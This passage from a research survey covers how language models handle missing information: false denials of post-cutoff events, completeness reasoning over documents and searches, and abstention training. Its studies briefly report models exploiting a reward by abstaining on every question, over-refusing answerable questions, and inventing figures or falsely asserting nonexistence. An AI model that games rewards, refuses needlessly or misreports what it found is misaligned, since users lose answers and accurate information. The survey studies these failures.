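| No reliable basis | 398 | 2.31 |

The model acknowledged that it had nothing reliable to go on for about half of the claims, and it was much less confident about these. General knowledge can be a good reason to reject a claim about a later event. For example, a model can doubt that the 2024 World Economic Forum implanted microchips in people without having read about the meeting. Only 17% of the claims about that meeting fell under "no basis", compared with 55–63% for the Olympics, the bridge and two other topics.

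The "no basis" answers also predicted how well the model could judge claims. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini played various Americans and rated how believable claims were from 1 to 7. On average, it rated 40 true claims about the eight events 0.28 points higher than the false claims for which it had reported no basis. The difference was 1.27 points for false claims on which it had reported general knowledge.

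But the researchers asked for grounds only on false claims, so a model that denied everything would have made no mistakes. The list also has no option for "I would have known about this". A model that rejected a claim for that reason would have had to choose "no basis" or "general knowledge", so its actual reason would not appear in the results. Adding that option and including true claims would make this a direct test of the error in the Maduro case.

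Without special instructions, GPT-4o-mini gave true claims about later events an average rating of 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so its ratings mostly indicated uncertainty.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's average belief in the true claims started higher, at 5.26, but fell to 4.82 after it was given a description of the persuasion tactics common in misinformation. Its belief in the false claims did not fall. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, belief in the true claims rose instead. So suspicion of misinformation can make a model doubt real events that aren't in its training data. This effect came from a prompt, though, and training against misinformation may work differently.

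### Stating the date, searching first and hedging

Developers can put today's date in the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, this changed models' answers to direct questions about the year in 94.6% of cases, but it changed the year implied by their choice of verbs in only 1.7%. A model could therefore correctly say that it is 2026 and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future. Nobody has shown that the implied year affects whether a model denies events, but a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

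Qian and colleagues tried the opposite, telling models to answer as if it were an earlier date. GPT-5 then claimed to know the outcome for 1% of facts instead of 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed (75% compared with 76%), so the instruction affected its claims about its knowledge rather than its recall. This is a problem for researchers who want a model to forget the outcome, but encouraging for correcting false denials, which are also mistaken claims about what a model knows. The effect isn't dependable, because the same instruction made DeepSeek-V3.2 claim knowledge *more* often, 46% of the time instead of 37%.

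A model also has to compare the date with its cutoff. Models often get their cutoff wrong, so it would help to state both dates and to treat the last several months before the cutoff as poorly covered.

Searching the web solves more of the problem, because it can supply the missing fact. Two days after the raid, CJR asked ChatGPT the same question as WIRED, and it searched and answered correctly. CJR concludes that the system that decides when to search caused the original failure. This may be right, but Marcus found that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem within hours, so the later answer may only reflect that fix. A failure to search also explains only why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it denied the event instead of saying that it didn't know.

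A model's decision to search can depend on the same faulty estimate of r. A model that expects it would know about an event has little reason to look it up. Requiring a search before the model denies a claim about current events would be safer than leaving the choice to the model.

In Yang and colleagues' test, web search raised GPT-4o's overall score from 64.50% to 83.83% and corrected 53% of its earlier errors. That probably overstates the benefit, because they used search only on claims the model had got wrong, so it could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When Sun and colleagues gave seven models accurate evidence against older verdicts that were wrong but consistent, the models corrected only 25–44% of them. Sun and colleagues also found that models generally accepted news they had missed more readily than they gave up a confident mistake.

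Hedging by date means stating the period the model's information covers, for example "I have no record of this, but my information ends in September 2024". The date must also limit what the model concludes. Perplexity added "as of late 2025", but still told the user that such claims probably came from misinformation. The stated date can also be wrong. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model answering that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", when he died in March of that year. A model whose data end in 2024 has no basis for saying that anyone is alive in 2025.

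A model that hedges too widely withholds answers it could have got right. GPT-5 answered that it didn't know 46% of the financial facts from the period its training covered, but it picked the right value for 75% of those when it had to choose.

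## Inferring "no" from a document or search that lacks the fact

When a model answers from a supplied document, researchers can state in the prompt how much the document covers. They can then change only that statement and check whether the model's answer changes. This tests the second premise of the inference, that a record would exist if the claim were true, without uncertainty about what the model learned in training.

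### When a source is complete enough

*When Absence Is Evidence* gives the example of a user who asks whether any paper at a conference called MLConf 2024, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model's context contains a list of titles, none of which includes the phrase, and the right answer depends on where the list came from.

| Source of the list | Right answer |
|---|---|
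| Top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown |
| Official index of titles for the whole conference | No |
| Official index of titles for the main track only | Unknown |

The main-track index is complete, but it covers only part of what the user asked about. A missing title therefore supports "no" only if the source completely covers everything the question asks about.

Database researchers call this local closed-world reasoning, because it treats some parts of a source as closed and leaves the rest open. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes a database that could have a complete list of Bob Dylan's albums but only some of the artists who covered him. If an album isn't listed, Dylan didn't release it, but an artist who isn't listed may well have covered him.

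If nobody has declared which parts of a database are complete, programs often assume that a database with at least one value for a property has all of them, so that if it lists one of a politician's children, it lists every child. *Machine Knowledge* reports that this is often right, though studies have found people with only some of their children listed. For a few kinds of fact, even the full closed-world assumption is reasonable. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) points out that someone whom a database doesn't list as the president of any country most likely isn't one.

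The rule for the conference index is stricter than the Bayesian formula, because it requires the answer "unknown" whenever the expected recall, r, is below 1. If 80% of the conference's papers were in the main track, r for the main-track index would be 0.8, and finding nothing there would lower the probability of an even-odds claim from 0.5 to 0.17. "Probably not" would then be a better answer than "unknown", but the tests below don't include it as an option.

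### The same list from a different source

CROWN-QA, the test in *When Absence Is Evidence*, contains 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples about subjects such as student records, grant rules and medical contraindications. The examples in each pair have the same question and the same listed facts, and differ only in how they describe the source. Neither contains the fact in question. In one pair, both sources list the same three titles from a fictional conference. The right answer is "no" when the source is a "master index" and "unknown" when it is a "highlights digest".

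A model can make two kinds of mistake. Over-closure is answering "no" when the source doesn't cover the question, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when it does. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

| Model | Instructions | Over-closure | Under-closure | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No rule | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
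| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule | 26.9% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule, reason step by step | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 13.0% | 30.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | No rule | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule | 44.6% | 5.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule, reason step by step | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 31.0% | 6.8% | 62.3% |
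| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No rule | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule | 13.3% | 19.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule, reason step by step | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 12.1% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

Without the rule, all three models answered "no" too readily. Stating the rule and having them reason step by step raised the share of correct pairs in every model. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if unsure halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. The same instruction lowered Gemma's over-closure by 13.6 percentage points and barely raised its under-closure. In another condition, where the models reviewed their first answers, Qwen over-closed in only 8.8% of cases but under-closed in 42.3%.

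Most errors came from examples where the model had to infer from the type of source whether a list was complete. When the text said whether the list was complete or partial, models that were given the rule and reasoned step by step got 95–100% of pairs right. With the same instructions, they got only 6–15% right when the only clue was a phrase such as "master index" or "highlights digest". They usually answered "no" correctly for complete sources, but they also answered "no" for digests, activity feeds, update bulletins and briefing summaries. Gemma, given the rule but not asked to reason, answered "no" for all of these partial sources.

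All three models, under every set of instructions, over-closed more often on partial sources, such as a highlights digest, than on sources that were complete for the wrong scope, such as a main-track index. Models that estimated r and answered "no" when it was high would do the reverse, because a digest leaves out most papers while a main-track index probably includes most of them. The index may be easier to judge because a model can compare "main track" with the wording of the question, whereas it has to know what a digest normally leaves out.

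The researchers also had the models write down the scope of the question, then the coverage of the source, then whether the source covered the question. In 45–72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the first mistake was in describing the source's coverage. This is the document version of misjudging r, though what a model writes down may not be how it reached its answer.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

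CROWN-QA also includes 533 sets of questions based on real documents. Of these, 266 use title lists from an archive of computational linguistics papers, and the rest use US drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees either the whole section, one complete subsection, or the label's Highlights, which carry a notice that they don't include all the information needed to use the drug.

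The table shows how often each model answered correctly when it had the rule and reasoned step by step.

| Documents | Model | Complete source ("no") | Complete for a narrower scope ("unknown") | Incomplete source ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings | Qwen3.5-9B | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Proceedings | Gemma-4-12B | 100.0% | 93.6% | 3.4% |
| Proceedings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
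| Drug labels | Qwen3.5-9B | 94.8% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Drug labels | Gemma-4-12B | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Drug labels | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |

The incomplete lists of papers caused far more errors than the incomplete drug labels, probably because only the labels had a notice that something was missing. Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference for the proceedings. Given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question, even with the full index. Gemma answered "no" to nearly all of them.

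All three models are small, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. But the results show that a model can apply the rule well when a source's coverage is stated and still fail to recognise an incomplete source.

### When the prompt declares what is complete

In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) removed the need to infer coverage by stating in their prompts which kinds of fact are complete and how to treat anything missing.

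In one scenario, a piece of software called Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval, but the prompt doesn't include Service F's approval status. The model must judge whether Service F may go live. It first applies the rule, which can't establish permission without evidence of approval. The answer then depends on which information the prompt describes as complete.

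| Assumption | Facts declared complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All kinds | False |
| Local closed world | Approvals and permissions to go live | False |

If the local version assumed only that the list of approvals was complete, Service F would definitely lack approval, but the right answer about its permission would be "unknown", because a service might have permission for some other reason. The model therefore has to check whether the list covers the kind of fact it has been asked about.

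ClosureBench has 320 scenarios, each tested under all three assumptions. In 128 of them, the stated facts settle the question, so the answer never changes. In the other 192, the answer depends on the assumption, and a model gets credit for a scenario only if all three answers are right. A program that made the same assumption every time would answer 70% of all questions correctly but get no credit for any of the 192 scenarios.

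| Model | All questions | Scenarios whose answer changes | Local rule, "false" is right | Local rule, "unknown" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
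| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |

Three models never answered "false" under the local rule when "unknown" was right, but often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant facts complete. Mistral Small did badly in both cases. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score makes it unlikely that the questions are unclear. It is also older than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this.

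These mistakes carry over to actions. In another version, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. It should deny Service F's request if the records of approvals and permissions are complete, and ask for more information if neither is. When a complete record justified a denial, both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information 21–23% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout 45.6%.

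Belardinelli and colleagues also used 100 three-turn conversations to test whether models could keep track of coverage. The prompt first declares nothing complete, then everything, and finally only some kinds of fact. Nearly all the models switched correctly from "unknown" to "false" at the second turn. In half of the conversations, the final list still includes the kind of fact in question, so the answer should stay "false" at the third turn. But Mistral Medium went back to "unknown" in 33% of these, Mistral Small in 79% and Llama 4 Scout in 97%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 4%. Some models seem to have reacted to the list getting shorter without checking what was still on it.

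Another version gives the model one complete source and one partial source. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered "false" based on a gap in the partial source about 30% of the time, but rarely ignored the complete one. Mistral Medium made the opposite error, treating a gap in the complete source as inconclusive 29% of the time.

### Why the two tests find opposite errors

The models in CROWN-QA mostly answered "no" too often, while those in ClosureBench mostly answered "unknown" too often. This is probably because models often had to infer coverage in CROWN-QA, whereas ClosureBench declared it. If a list is incomplete and the text doesn't say so, a model that assumes the list is complete will wrongly treat missing facts as false. An explicit declaration of coverage makes that mistake easier to avoid, but a model can still ignore the declaration and treat a missing fact as unknown.

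CROWN-QA supports the first half of this explanation. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 100% of pairs right when the text stated the coverage and 15.1% when the model had to infer the coverage from the kind of source. There is less evidence for the second half, because the two tests have no models in common and ClosureBench also requires models to apply logical rules and offers "true" as a third answer. A better comparison would be to run the same models on ClosureBench with the declarations replaced by descriptions of the sources.

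### Noticing that something is missing

Both tests use short texts where the missing fact is easy to look for. In longer documents, a model may not notice that there is no record, which is the first premise of the inference. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The original and the copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

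Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average F1 score, 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% with reasoning, and GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%. Three of the models were much better at finding lines that the researchers had *added*, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The models date from early 2025, and an agent that can run code could now solve the task with a short program that compares the two texts.

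The researchers' explanation is that the model's attention heads can attend to the tokens in an added line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker that shows where to look would help any reader. The deleted line also still appears in the original, so the model can attend to it there. The harder step may be checking every line of the original against the copy.

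Later studies found the same weakness in models that review other work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave model reviewers answer keys that were intact, had a wrong word added, or had a right word left out. The reviewers removed wrong words more often than they removed words from intact keys. But they restored missing words no more often than they added words to intact keys, even when they could check a list of 15 candidate words against a clear rule.

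In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a panel checked the errors that models had reported after reviewing clinical notes. It upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. The best prompt found by an automatic search had the reviewer go through items one by one, which turns a search for gaps into a series of checks for things that should be present.

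### What an empty search shows

A web search is harder to interpret than an official index because nobody states what it covers. Many search tools also give no sign when they fail, returning their best matches even if none is relevant. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that such tools rarely report what share of the relevant documents they found, and that many others return only a first page without indicating what they left out.

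Related but inconclusive pages can mislead a model more than an empty result would. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) had a model judge claims labelled "not enough information". Moving from a small collection of selected Wikipedia pages to the full collection reduced the model's correct verdicts from 24 to 6 out of 34 claims in one set, and from 25 to 8 out of 31 in another. Almost all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of these verdicts may be defensible, if the full collection contained evidence that the people who labelled the claims hadn't seen.

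Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what models do when a search tool reports that it found nothing. They removed every passage that could answer a question from a Wikipedia index, then varied what the tool returned. The table shows how often three models abstained on 257 of these questions.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
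|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 15.2% | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| An empty list | 85.6% | 25.3% | 2.3% |
| A message that the index may lack the information | 90.7% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| The same message, suggesting a new search or "unknown" | 94.9% | 69.6% | 6.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually answered from memory instead. When Opus received the message that the index might lack the information, it answered 46.3% of the questions correctly and 46.3% incorrectly, though the automatic scoring probably counted some right answers as wrong. Answering from memory isn't unreasonable, since the facts were real and only the index lacked them, but a user should know that the search didn't confirm the answer.

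An unsuccessful search can also cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. When *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the supporting documents from a search index, every model tested did worse with the search tool than without it.

An empty result can even come from a query that the database didn't understand. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The term "vp" returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned none, without an error message. In 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, models told the user that nothing existed 41% of the time and invented a figure 12% of the time. They tried another term in only 11 runs, and never found the right one. The fault lay largely with the tool, because the failures disappeared when the researchers added the accepted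 terms to its formal description. (They are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the databases.)

A query that the database can't interpret has an r of zero. One way to check for this is to run the same kind of search for something known to be there, as Mazor's shopper did with the mandarin.

Repeated searches can make the evidence stronger. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to work out how much. Let p be the probability that a record exists, and α the chance that one search finds it if it does. After k empty searches,

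P(record exists) = p(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

If p and α are both 0.5, one empty search lowers the probability to 0.33, two lower it to 0.20 and three to 0.11, assuming that each search has an independent chance of success. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a model searched for "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", and all three searches returned nothing because the database used a different term. Searches that fail for the same reason, as these did, provide little more evidence than one would.

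Even a thorough search shows only that the source has no record. To conclude that the claim is false, one also needs to know whether the source would have recorded it:

r = P(source records the fact, if true) × P(search finds the record, if it exists)

Suppose that three searches would find an existing record 87.5% of the time. If the source would report 95% of changes of government, finding nothing lowers the probability that a country has a new prime minister from 0.5 to 0.14. If the source would report only 10% of changes of ownership at village shops, finding nothing lowers the probability that a shop has a new owner from 0.5 to only 0.48.

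Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chatbots abstain when asked about invented terms, probably because the search returns no matches. But an English-language search may also return nothing for a real term in another language. In that case the chatbot should say "I found no record of this" rather than deny that the term exists.

Tools could make this easier to judge. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labelling each lookup as successful, empty, failed or out of date, so that when a hospital's database times out, a model doesn't report that the hospital has no free beds. Whether an empty result counts as "no" would still depend on what the source covers. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that a tool that returns only the first match can't show whether there is a second. The tool would need to return a full list or a count.

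### From documents to a model's own knowledge

No one can give a model a list of the subjects that its parametric knowledge covers completely. The nearest equivalent is a stated knowledge cutoff, but it gives only a date, and knowledge often becomes sparse before then. ClosureBench therefore shows that some models can apply the rule when given the coverage, but not that they can estimate r for what they learned in training.

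The examples in CROWN-QA where models had to infer coverage are a closer comparison to answering from memory, because judging what a digest leaves out is a little like judging what training data leave out. Models mostly answered "no" too often in these examples, but when asked about invented things, many models describe them instead of denying that they exist. A missing item is easy to see in a short list, whereas a model that answers from memory can produce a plausible answer without any sign that it lacks a record, and so may never judge whether its training data would cover the subject.

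Researchers could test this by controlling what a model learns. For example, they could train it on a complete archive of news from one fictional town and a few scattered reports from another, then ask about a fire that neither set of texts mentions. A model that had learned how fully its training data covered each town would answer "no" more often for the first. Researchers could then train the model on an explicit statement that the first archive is complete, to see whether it can apply a stated rule to its own memory or only to a document in its prompt.

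## Choosing between denying, admitting ignorance and guessing

A model that finds no record of a claim can deny the claim, admit ignorance, or guess. The best choice depends on how confident the model is and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Why tests reward guessing

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong date or "I don't know." A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice on any question graded this way, whatever a model believes about the answer. Models trained to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

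Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Their remedy is to state the cost of a mistake in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability c of being right can then expect

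expected score = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula yields 3.) Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0.

How cautious a model should be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and stating the threshold in the prompt lets the same model adjust to each case. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

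### When a denial is worth the risk

A denial is also an answer, so the same rule can cover it. A model should reply "false" only if its confidence that the claim is false exceeds t. The table applies this rule at t = 0.75 to a claim that had a 50% chance of being true before the model searched its memory and found nothing. The table assumes that the memory contains no false records.

| Expected recall (r) | Belief that the claim is false | Expected score for "false" | Better answer |
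|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.81 | "False" |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.08 | "False", barely |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.89 | "Unknown" |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | "Unknown" |

The answer changes at r = 0.67. More generally, if p is the probability of the claim before the search, denial pays when

r > [1 − (1 − p)/t] / p

For a claim that was 90% likely to be true, r would have to exceed 0.96.

A model that misjudges r will lose points, and its own estimates won't show the loss. If r is 0.10 but the model acts as if it were 0.95, its estimated gain from each denial is 0.81 points, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.89.

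Ordinary grading encourages unfounded denials as well as invented facts. When "unknown" earns no points and wrong answers lose none, a model should pick whichever of "true" and "false" is more likely. If a claim had even odds to begin with and the model doesn't recall it, "false" is more likely whenever r is above zero, even if r is only 0.10. A model trained this way could learn to deny almost anything it doesn't recall.

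The right threshold also depends on who is asking. A journalist who is told that a real raid never happened may drop the story, but would look it up if told "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally reflect such harms, but consider this impractical because the harms differ between problems and users.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Many tests of abstention use "known unknowns", such as whether we are alone in the universe. Nobody knows the answer, and a model can learn this from the many texts that discuss the question, so it can abstain without detecting a gap in its own knowledge. A question about the mayor of a small town is different, because somebody knows the answer even if the model hasn't learned it.

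*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, an early test of this kind. It contains 1,032 questions that three analysts agreed were unanswerable, mostly about scientific mysteries, personal preferences, philosophy and the future. It also contains 2,337 similar questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. GPT-4's F1 score for recognising the unanswerable questions was 75.47%, compared with an average of 84.93% for two human volunteers, though both figures come from samples of 100 questions.

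SelfAware counts "I don't know" as a mistake on any answerable question. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of those questions correctly, so admitting ignorance about the rest would have lowered its score. The test therefore measures whether a model recognises questions that nobody can answer.

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger set called Known-Unknown Questions. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions without definite answers, and the researchers matched them with 3,447 answerable ones. Training on this set raised the F1 score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, slightly above GPT-4's 0.762. The trained models became slightly less accurate on answerable questions.

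About 15% of the unanswerable questions contain a false assumption, such as which city would hold the next Olympics "if Detroit hadn't been elected". The best reply is to deny the assumption by saying that Detroit was not elected. The training examples instead taught the model to first say that the answer may be unknown and then explain why. A model can score well on this set without learning when to answer "false" rather than "unknown".

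### Reasoning models that don't abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others lack necessary details or are unclear about what the user wants. Still others are "stale", meaning the answer may have changed since the model's training. Only the stale questions depend on what a particular model could have learned.

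The researchers created some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems, which left too little information to solve them. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled.

Twenty language models often recognised questions with no known answer but did worse on other kinds of questions they should have declined to answer. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. On one set of stale questions, models that were more accurate overall tended to abstain less often when they should have.

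Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models these were built from. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average, and the drop appeared even in maths and science. They often invented details that the questions left out. Letting one of them reason longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

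Doubt appeared more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Failing to recall a claim after long reasoning is stronger evidence against it, but this doesn't help the user if the model answers anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is a reward for correct, definite answers. They found some support in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published copies from each stage of training. It abstained less often after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this, although Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test a different reward.

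The models in AbstentionBench are old, and later work suggests that reasoning need not have this effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstained better when they were rewarded for reasoning efficiently.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates models, has published newer results from AA-Omniscience, its test of difficult factual questions. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

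Subtracting the score from the percentage of right answers gives the percentage of wrong ones. Whatever remains is abstentions and perhaps some incomplete answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked higher because they gave fewer wrong answers relative to right ones. GPT-6 Astra led its later ranking with 44 points, one more than Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 has a large lead in its newest figures.

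Claude Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as its predecessor without abstaining more often, so it seems to have improved mainly by knowing more. On the 21% of questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining.

A low hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in the ranking that GPT-6 Astra led. This tiny model presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and perhaps many that it could.

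### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, trained models to report uncertainty about facts they hadn't learned. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set, and the researchers compare its answers with the right ones.
2. They add "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model got the question right, and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong.
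3. They train the model on these examples.

At test time, the model answers a question and then reports whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues measured how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, using a score that is 100% when every right answer ranks first. For a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model on exam questions, R-Tuning scored 68.87%, compared with 51.93% for ordinary training. On subjects outside the training set, the figures were 77.41% and 67.38%. But in one test on unfamiliar subjects, the 7-billion-weight model did better with ordinary training.

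Later methods teach the model to abstain. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) built a set of "I don't know" examples from a model's own right and wrong answers, along with pairs of better and worse responses.

The main drawback of training a model to say "I don't know" is over-refusal, which means declining questions that the model could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two causes. Very similar questions can have opposite labels, so the model learns to refuse both. The model may also become able, during training, to answer a question that is still labeled "I don't know".

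Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model generates several responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that the usual right-or-wrong reward doesn't teach abstention because it scores an invented answer and "I don't know" equally. TruthRL instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

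However, a model can exploit this reward by abstaining. Early in training, many sets of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions earn the highest reward. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the abstention trap and found that models often ended up abstaining on every question.

KARL changes the reward according to what the model can recall. If at least one of its attempts at a question is right, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention loses 1. If every attempt fails, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. To avoid the trap, the researchers first use a simple right-or-wrong reward on some of the questions.

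The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The last two columns give each method's result per 100 questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 | −127 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6 | −30 |
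| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 13 | −75 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26 | −7 |

R-Tuning cut wrong answers by two thirds but also lost more than a third of the right ones. It did even worse on a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the model abstained 87.8% of the time and its right answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. In this table, KARL kept more right answers than TruthRL. It scores higher than TruthRL if a wrong answer loses 1 point but lower if a wrong answer loses 3, so the choice between them depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

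*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds a sentence to the prompt stating how much abstaining is worth, from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0, the model would do best to answer only when its confidence exceeded the stated value. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a similar threshold in tests. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also varied the reward for abstaining, and found that moderate values could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

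What a model learns about admitting ignorance may depend on how the prompt is worded. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with an "I don't know" instruction in half its prompts. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues had called refusal a general skill because it carried over to new subjects, but such a skill can still fail when the instructions change.

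### Is there one mechanism for abstaining?

Models also decline requests that are ambiguous or harmful. If all abstention came from one mechanism, training a model to admit ignorance might also make it refuse more harmless requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) looks for a shared mechanism.

They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in as little as possible:

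| Reason to abstain | Prompt that calls for abstention | Prompt the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
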